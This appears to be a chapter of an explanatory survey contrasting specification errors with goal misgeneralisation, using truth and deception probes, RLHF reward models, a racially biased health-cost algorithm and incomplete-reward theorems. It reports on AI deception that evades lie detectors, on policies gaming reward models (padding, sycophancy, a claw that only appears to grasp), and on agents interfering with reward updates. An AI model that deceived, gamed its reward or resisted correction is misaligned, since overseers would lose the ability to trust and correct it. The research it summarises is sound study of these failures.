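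Bürger and colleagues also removed t_G and t_P from the activations for city statements and trained another probe on what was left. It could still separate true from false statements about cities, including negated ones, but it failed on other topics. So the activations contain further proxies for truth that work within a single topic, and testing on negations alone doesn't reveal them. They balanced their training across topics to reduce this problem.

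### Tests on new kinds of truth and lying

In tests from 2025 and 2026, probes trained on some kinds of factual statement also worked well on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. These probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

Truth probes do less well when judging a statement takes several steps. In one task, Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". The facts were still city locations, as in the easy tasks, but truth became detectable only in later layers, and probes transferred much less well. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the directions that probes found, and could improve their transfer to factual tasks.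 *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) corrupted the statements instead of making them harder, and also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for most pairs of tasks point in nearly unrelated directions, and that transfer works mainly between tasks that require recalling facts. Its threshold for "near-orthogonal" is a generous one, a cosine similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), but the failures of transfer don't depend on that threshold.

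*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on a set of "expectation-inverted" lies scored well below chance on the five types, with an AUC of about 0.28, much as the early probes did on negations. Probes trained on all the domains together worked well on all of them.

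*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also found that more varied training helped. Deception probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile when the inputs changed. After Kumar added varied writing styles to the training data, the probes averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. This result applies only to changes in style, just as the benefit of adding negations applies only to negation.

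*Rift* (2026), a small study, trained separate probes on lies about geography, science and history, using 12 facts for each subject, and every probe worked perfectly on the other two subjects. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned a surface structure that the examples shared. Its transfer test, like Azaria and Mitchell's three years earlier, varied the topic of the statements but not their form.

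Two recent tests separated what a model says from what it would otherwise treat as true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The researchers, who include Bürger, call for training data in which truth is no longer correlated with other concepts.

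Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and contradict them in their answers. On 31 other models that were only prompted to lie, lie detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82%, but partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to verify the beliefs.

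Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false, so even a perfect truth detector would miss some deception.

### Whether the probes had found truth

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes were probably detecting some other feature that happened to correlate with truth in training. Bürger and colleagues argue that a probe trained only on affirmative statements detects a mixture that includes truth. Either explanation could account for a probe that fails on negated statements. They disagree partly about whether the language model contains a general representation of truth that a better probe could find.

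Marks and Tegmark took the difference between LLaMA-2-13B's average activations for true and false statements, including negated ones, and added it to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's answers 85% of the way towards those it gave for true statements. Subtracting the difference from the activations for true statements moved the answers 97% of the way towards those for false ones. The model evidently uses something along the direction of this difference when it classifies statements as true or false.

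But a direction trained to separate probable from improbable text, without truth labels, had effects of 70% and 54% in the same experiment. As a classifier of truth, it did worse than chance on some datasets. So a direction can change the model's verdicts without reliably indicating truth.

Models may also develop such a representation because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which improved its predictions. This supports Azaria and Mitchell's reasoning, although a result from a toy model can't establish that large models learn the distinction for the same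 reason.

When a probe fails to transfer, this is evidence against the probe more than against the idea that the model represents truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* makes this point, since a single direction worked across all its domains once the training data covered them. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe with thousands of weights may combine several proxies, one for each training domain. Testing the probe on a domain left out of training would give better evidence.

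Levinstein and Herrmann's strongest argument is that a probe learns to predict labels, so researchers must train it on statements they can label with confidence. Such statements tend to be easy to verify and widely believed, and a probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would pass the usual tests. Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments can't separate truth from common belief. Researchers could make some progress by adding popular misconceptions, labelled false. But to separate "true" from "accepted by experts", they would need statements that experts are wrong about, which nobody would know how to label.

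## Learned reward models

Researchers can train a truth detector on statements that everybody labels the same way, but no such labels exist for "a helpful answer". People also find it hard to give a single answer a meaningful score, and easier to say which of two answers is better. Engineers therefore collect such comparisons, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its scores to train a second system, usually a language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model relies on a proxy, the second system can earn more reward by producing more of the proxy.

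### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r. Engineers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that the crate sorter used. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 points gives 0.98. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

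At this stage the reward model is a classifier that sorts pairs of answers into "first is better" and "second is better", and engineers can test it on held-back pairs. They then use it for a different task, training the language model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The engineers also subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original behaviour.

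### When the better answer is always longer

Suppose a reward model scores answers with r = w_q·q + w_l·l, where q is an answer's quality in points and l is its length in hundreds of words. In every training comparison, one answer was a point better and 100 words longer than the other, and people chose it because it was better. Length is an unvaried dimension here because it never varied independently of quality. The chosen answer's reward was always higher by w_q + w_l, so the comparisons can determine the sum of the weights but not each weight separately.

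If training stops when the sum is 4, all of these weights fit equally well:

| w_q | w_l | Probability of the human choice | Reward for adding 300 useless words | Reward if those words also lower quality by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | +6 | +3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | +12 | +12 |

As in the crate sorter, weights that start at zero stay equal, so training ends with the weights in the second row. Comparing answers of equal length could reveal the problem, because the weights in the second row would give the better answer a probability of 0.88, and those in the third only 0.5.

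A language model trained on the second row's rewards gains 2 points for making an answer one point better and 6 points for adding 300 useless words. It may not be able to write a better answer, but it can nearly always add words. It gains from padding even when this makes the answer worse.

The penalty for moving away from the original behaviour limits this, but doesn't prevent it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the language model originally chose a padded version of an answer 1% of the time and the plain version otherwise, and the padded version scores 6 points more. The best policy pads 17% of the time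 when β is 2, and 80% of the time when β is 1. The figure would stay at 1% if the reward model scored only quality and the padding made the answer neither better nor worse.

### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

A reward model scores answers from a system that is being trained to raise those scores, so answers it overrates become more common and answers it underrates become rarer. Underrating loses some good answers but usually does less damage. By contrast, a classifier that detects chest drains makes mistakes on whichever patients arrive, and they don't change their X-rays to get a better score.

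Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 so badly that it scores higher than any good answer. If people use the reward model to check answers as they come in, the error affects one answer in 1,000. If engineers have the language model write 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, they will keep an overrated answer about 6% of the time. With 1,000 answers to choose from, they will keep an overrated one about 63% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how the reward model will perform once another system optimises against it.

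Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the difference in three simulated tasks for a robot arm: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label comparisons between recordings of a skilled robot with varying amounts of random movement added. For each task, they gave a reward model all the information it needed, trained it on 52,326 comparisons, and then trained a new robot policy on its scores.

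| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the second policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so these failures didn't come from poor training of the second policy. In feeding, the reward model gave the second policy 277 and the other policy 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

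In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards usually also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the backward movement, and the policy trained on its scores moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

In the reaching task, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm at the target. But speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the recordings, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. That weight hardly mattered for the recorded movements, but it produced a large reward once the arm spun much faster than in any recording.

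In the reaching task, speed and joint angles had no effect on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant features from the reward model's inputs, the policy performed much better, and the more they left in, the worse it performed. Removing irrelevant features didn't help in the feeding task, because the feature the reward model had used wrongly, the spoon's position, was relevant.

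In a separate feeding experiment, the reward model could not observe the food, which made the food an unmeasured dimension. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe the food. The policy itself did not need to observe the food as long as the reward took it into account. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.

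Accuracy was a poor predictor of the policy's behaviour throughout. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the reward model's training data, but it then performed even worse.

### Longer answers from language models

Singhal and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, using three collections of comparisons. One contained human ratings of answers to general questions, another technical answers ranked by upvotes, and the third automatically generated conversations. They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

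| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The last row shows how much the reward rose within groups of answers of similar length. On general questions, nearly all the improvement in reward came from writing longer answers.

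The shorter answer often won in these data, so length and quality were separable. But the reward models relied heavily on length, apparently because they learned little else. Their predictions were close to even on most training comparisons, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. On general questions, the reward model was right 61.5% of the time, only slightly better than always choosing the longer answer.

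Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. In the three settings, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's answers 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favoured length themselves, and longer answers can also be more informative. The experiment therefore shows that the reward models added little to a crude rule, but not that the longer answers were worse.

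The researchers then balanced the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well for technical questions, where the answers were shorter and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. For general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. For conversations, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

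### What newer reward models overvalue

Length is one of several proxies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

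The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. A reward model's strong preference for a style is therefore not always an error.

All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of human preferences. In a sample from it, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it for other qualities that accompanied the jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied one feature at a time, people on average slightly disliked answers with more of these features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

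Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them among the best available. On mathematics questions, the oldest model gave verbose answers too much credit, but several newer ones gave them too little. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the models now sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

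All five reward models also penalised uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". They also used agreement with the user as a proxy. The researchers selected questions that each model got right, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

### Removing one proxy at a time

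Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on rewritten pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people then fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Fein and colleagues changed a reward model's activations rather than its training. They took the difference between its average activations for verbose and concise answers, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for true and false statements, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the errors from length, and similar corrections worked for uncertainty and for the order of the options. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to no lower than 69.3%. But they couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

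*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the final weights of a reward model and chooses which features to correct for each new dataset. On comparisons where style conflicted with human preference, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from about 33% to 51%, which is still only about as good as guessing. Language models that used one of the edited reward models became less wordy and less sycophantic, and an automated judge rated their quality about the same.

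Correcting one bias can also make other problems worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a recent reward model and subtracted points for every token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. RLHF without the length penalty had left both confidence and accuracy unchanged. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

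They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has worked or has only shifted the pressure to another proxy. This holds even if the test includes the true reward for every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the language model gives after training, and those depend partly on how it behaved beforehand. Their proof describes four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test results, but the correction succeeds cleanly for only one of them.

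Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then measuring several features of the results, including length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind. Even this test can't rule out a shift to an unmeasured feature.

### One gap with two names

A reward model misgeneralises when it learns the wrong rule from correct feedback, for example by learning to favour longer answers from comparisons that people made correctly. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, meaning that a learned reward does well on test comparisons but produces poor behaviour when another system optimises it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" and compares the problem to the CoinRun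 agent's mistake.

For the language model, the same gap is a specification error, because its score function, the reward model, rates padding highly. A language model that pads its answers has learned what it was rewarded for, whereas the CoinRun agent received the right reward and still learned the wrong goal. However, if the engineers treat both stages as one system trained on the human comparisons, the padding looks like goal misgeneralisation again. In either case, training the language model for longer on the same reward would produce more padding, so the engineers need to repair the reward model, for example by adding comparisons in which the longer answer is worse.

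If the human comparisons favour the wrong answers, the error starts in the reward model's training data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a robot claw that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grab a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the raters rewarded this because it looked like grasping. They couldn't tell how far the claw was from the ball, so their feedback left out that dimension.

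Labels from AI systems can have the same problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of Gemma, a language model that was following a written constitution. The reward model scored answers with a rubric, a list of named features, so the weight on each feature was visible. The constitution discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Leaving information out of a rubric can also help, because the reward model then has less capacity to learn biases that depend on that information.

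Sometimes we cannot tell from a bad output where the error began. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. This would be goal misgeneralisation if, as Shah and colleagues speculate, the model had trained mostly on innocent questions, where "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" earn the same reward.

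But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If the raters would have preferred the detailed advice, the feedback was wrong by the designers' standards and InstructGPT did what the feedback rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Alternatively, the raters might have rejected the advice, but the reward model scored it highly because it had learned to favour informative answers. Settling the question would require knowing which answers the raters chose for harmful questions and how the reward model scored the same answers.

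Making the second system more capable doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions normally reduce capability failures, but they can increase goal misgeneralisation if the scores are biased, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, if a feeding robot aims for a point 10 centimetres behind the patient's mouth, but poor predictions make it miss by up to 15 centimetres in either direction, it will sometimes reach the mouth by accident. With perfect predictions, it will hit its target every time and never feed the patient.

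## When the reward or the label is wrong instead

A classifier can accurately predict what its designers trained it to predict, even on new cases, and still fail because they chose the wrong thing to predict. The failure already affects the people or objects in the training data, so it can happen without any unusual cases. Ordinary tests miss it because the test cases have the same kind of label.

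### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. Its stated goal was to predict health needs, but its developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

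A patient's costs depend on both how sick the patient is and how much care the patient manages to get. Cost still looked like a reasonable label because sick people generally cost more, insurers already record every payment, and the programmes are partly meant to save money.

The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

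The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments and lower trust in the health system. A tool that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, and improving its cost predictions won't correct this.

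Illness was an unscored dimension. It varied from patient to patient, and the diagnosis codes the algorithm received gave it information about who was ill. But training rewarded the algorithm for using that information only when doing so improved its predictions of spending.

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores.

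| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it had been trained on, but the others did almost as well. A developer comparing them on accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label, yet that choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

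The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. After accounting for risk scores, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost, keeping the patients, features and training process the same. With the new label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A separate simulation roughly indicates how many patients the original ranking had missed. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the proportion of patients above the threshold who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%, well above the proportion under any of the retrained models.

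Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that standard checks on the label would not have caught the problem either, because they would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that can compare possible labels using only 1,024 patients, with equal numbers from each race. The method identified the label that distorted needs least, but people still had to supply the labels to compare.

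### Rewards that leave something out

An agent that acts on an incomplete reward can do more damage than the health algorithm, which only ranked patients, because the agent can use up things the reward omits to get more of what the reward includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens.

In their model, a user cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the world can't have more of one without less of another. Each attribute also has a lower limit. The user gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that reward as far as it can. The robot doesn't learn from data, so misgeneralisation can't explain its failures.

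Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lower limit. To prove this, suppose that an omitted attribute is above its lower limit. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. The reward would rise, so the robot had not yet settled.

For example, suppose the user's true value is √a + √b, where a and b add up to 10 and neither can be negative. The best split is a = b = 5, which gives a true value of about 4.47. If the reward is only √a, the robot ends with a = 10 and b = 0, and the true value is about 3.16.

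The reward may seem to work well at first. If the robot starts with a = 0 and b = 10, the true value to the user rises from 3.16 to 4.47 as the robot moves the first five units to a. A designer who stopped checking at that point would have seen only improvement. The value then falls, slowly at first, and is still 4 when a reaches 9. Moving the last unit lowers it by another 0.84.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated recommendation system. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewarded only the first two. The total value rose, levelled off and then fell. Rewarding any other pair of attributes also reduced the total value in the end.

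In the example with a and b, the loss is limited because b can't fall below zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of value u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u to the user must be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimising any incomplete reward will eventually push the true value below u.

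The proof again moves resources from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one. The set of states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest reward in the set. From that state, the robot can make the same trade and reach a state with a higher reward than any state worth at least u. A robot that pushes its reward towards the maximum will therefore eventually end up in states worth less than u.

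We can show this by changing the example so that the true value is (1 − e^(−a)) + (1 − e^(−b)) and b can be negative, like a debt. An even split is worth 1.99, and the split with a = 10 and b = 0 is worth 1.00. But the robot can continue to a = 15 and b = −5, gaining a little reward with every step, and that split is worth −146. If the true value were a + b, every split would be worth 10 and the incomplete reward would do no harm. It does harm under the first formula because each extra unit of a adds less value for the user, while each lost unit of b takes away more.

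Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute constant, any increase in its reward is a real gain for the user, though they admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The user can also keep replacing the reward, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the first example, that means rewarding a until it reaches 5 and then stopping the robot. Updating the reward works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, doesn't waste resources and doesn't interfere with the updates.

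The theorem also applies to a goal an agent learned by misgeneralising, since it holds wherever the incomplete goal came from. Langosco and colleagues cite it to argue that misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a capability failure. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A reward can also be wrong because it includes something it shouldn't. People may rate a situation highly because it is likely to lead to something good, and a reward model may then learn to reward the situation for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small constructed example, that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to severe misalignment. The agent that collected useless keys made a similar mistake, although it was rewarded only for opening chests. If people had trained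 it by rating how promising each maze looked, they might have given high ratings to mazes where it already held many keys, and the reward itself would then have been wrong.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) considers faulty rewards a fundamental problem and not merely the result of poor engineering. It compares them to contracts between people, which also leave things out. A human worker usually takes into account which actions the community would consider wrong, even if the contract doesn't mention them. The paper argues that an AI system will need technical tools to do the same.

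### Omitted payoffs in bail decisions

An *omitted payoff* is something that the decision-maker values but the label leaves out, as in the health algorithm. An omitted variable is instead missing from the inputs, as in the crate sorter without a sensor for life.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, checked for omitted payoffs in bail decisions. When judges in New York decide whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, state law allows them to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict this risk from the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In their simulations, jailing people in order of predicted risk either reduced failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in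 jail by about 42% without increasing failures to appear.

These gains would be misleading if the model achieved them by doing worse on something else judges value, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups fairly. The researchers found that jailing people in order of flight risk also reduced every other kind of crime they measured, including violent crime. A ranking designed to reduce racial disparities could do that too. But the choice of label still mattered, as they estimated that a model trained to predict violent crime could reduce murder, rape and robbery by 57.3% without jailing more people.

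An incomplete label is therefore not always harmful. In the bail study, the different kinds of crime were correlated, so a ranking based on one also reduced the others. Cost and illness were correlated too, but the relationship differed between Black and White patients. The theorem about incomplete rewards is consistent with the bail result because it applies to an agent that keeps changing the world to increase its reward, while the bail model only changes the order in which judges would jail people.

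*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap in systems that "predict one thing, while hoping for another". For example, a recommendation system predicts what people will click on, but its designers want to know what people prefer. People often click without thinking, so a perfect prediction of clicks could still be a poor guide to preferences.

### Two questions for telling the failures apart

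An engineer who finds a system behaving badly can check how the training score function would have rated that behaviour. If the rating is low, the system may have misgeneralised, but if it is high, the score function is wrong, which is a specification error. The engineer can also ask whether more varied training data would fix the fault without a change to the score function, since more varied data can fix misgeneralisation but a specification error needs a new score function.

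Suppose the crate sorter has a working sensor that detects life, and 50 of its 1,000 training objects were people or animals standing beyond 5 metres. A device labelled every object by position alone, so it labelled all 50 "crush". The sorter learns to crush everything beyond 5 metres, and gives "crush" a probability of 0.9997 for the surveyor at 9 metres.

For the surveyor, the device would print "crush", so the sorter's logarithmic score would be ln 0.9997, or −0.0003, just below the maximum of 0. A sorter equally confident about sparing her would score about −8. If the engineers had labelled her by hand, the two scores would be reversed. A million more living things labelled by the device would only confirm the rule. The engineers need to relabel the 50 living things, which changes the score function because the sorter is then scored against different labels.

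Neither repair is enough when an essential input is missing, as it is for the sorter without a sensor for life.

Shah and colleagues give another example in which the instructions cover a case that the training examples don't. They asked Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to work out expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked the user for the value of 6 before giving the answer. This went against the written instructions in the prompt, which were to give the answer once the values of all the variables were known.

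The table applies both questions to the main cases. "Low" means that the score function would have rated the bad behaviour badly.

| Case | Rating | Repair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter or pepper-stacker with no sensor for life | Low | New sensor | Capability failure by the stricter definition |
| Sorter that ignores its sensor, with hand labels | Low | Examples of living things | Misgeneralisation |
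| Sorter with labels based on position | High | New labels | Specification error |
| AI that maximises smiles and hormones | High | New definition of happiness | Specification error |
| Flight assistant, social assistant in a pandemic | Low | More varied examples | Misgeneralisation |
| Classifier that detects snow instead of wolves | Low | Wolves without snow | Misgeneralisation |
| Skin-lesion classifier that relies on ink | Low | Photographs without ink, possibly more information | Misgeneralisation by the looser definition at most |
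| CoinRun, cheese, keys, shields and trees | Low | More varied levels or longer training | Misgeneralisation |
| Sphere agent with a misleading guide | Low | Training with misleading guides | Misgeneralisation |
| Sphere agent with a flipped view, agent stuck in the lava grid | Low | Training on such views or layouts | Capability failure |
| Maze agents choosing between two new objects | Unclear | Decide which object is right, then train on it | Open |
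| Gopher asking for the value of 6 | Low | Examples with no unknowns | Misgeneralisation |
| Pneumonia model on asthmatics | High | Evidence about risk without hospital care | Specification error for admissions, none for forecasting |
| X-ray classifier that relies on chest drains | Low, but with little weight | More untreated patients, or more weight on them | Closer to misgeneralisation |
| Truth probes that fail on "not" | Low | Negated statements | Misgeneralisation |
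| Label-free truth probes that detect "not" | High | A score that measures truth | Specification error |
| Reward models that favour long answers or a spoon moving backwards | Low, if people judged correctly | Comparisons that separate the features | Misgeneralisation |
| Language model or robot trained on those rewards | High | New reward model | Specification error |
| Feeding robot whose reward model can't observe food | Low | New input for the reward model | Capability failure in the reward model |
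| Claw that only appears to grasp a ball, answers that only convince raters | High | Feedback based on the real result | Specification error |
| InstructGPT's advice on stealing | Unknown | Depends on what the raters preferred | Open |
| Health programme that predicts costs | High | New label | Specification error |
| Bail model with omitted payoffs | High | Labels for the missing outcomes | Specification error if those outcomes suffer |

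The ratings in the reward-model rows differ because each stage of training has its own score function.

### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Both failures can occur in the same system. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task designers want a system to do, the proxy objective they give it, and what it actually does. DeepMind's safety blog calls the first the "ideal" specification and the last the "revealed" one, according to Alexander in *AI and safety*, a 2018 message to a mailing list. The proxy objective, which the designers train the system on, can be called the design objective.

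| System | Ideal objective | Design objective | Revealed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Reach the coin | Reach the coin | Go right |
| Health programme | Find patients in need | Predict costs | Predict costs |
| Sorter with labels based on position | Crush distant crates and spare people | Crush anything distant | Crush anything distant |

A specification error is a difference between the ideal and design objectives, and misgeneralisation is a difference between the design and revealed objectives. A system can have both. The health programme might have learned to detect a billing code instead of predicting costs, and then failed when hospitals changed their codes. New labels alone might not remove its reliance on the code, so the developers would have to check for both problems.

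A labelling error and misgeneralisation can also cancel out. When the sorter's sensor used 1 for a crate and 3 for a person, and all the training objects were lifeless, the learned rule happened to spare the surveyor at 9 metres. The sorter would have learned the same weights if a device had labelled those objects by position. The design objective would then have been to crush her, and the sorter would have spared her only because it misgeneralised. A good result in one test therefore doesn't show that the labels were right.

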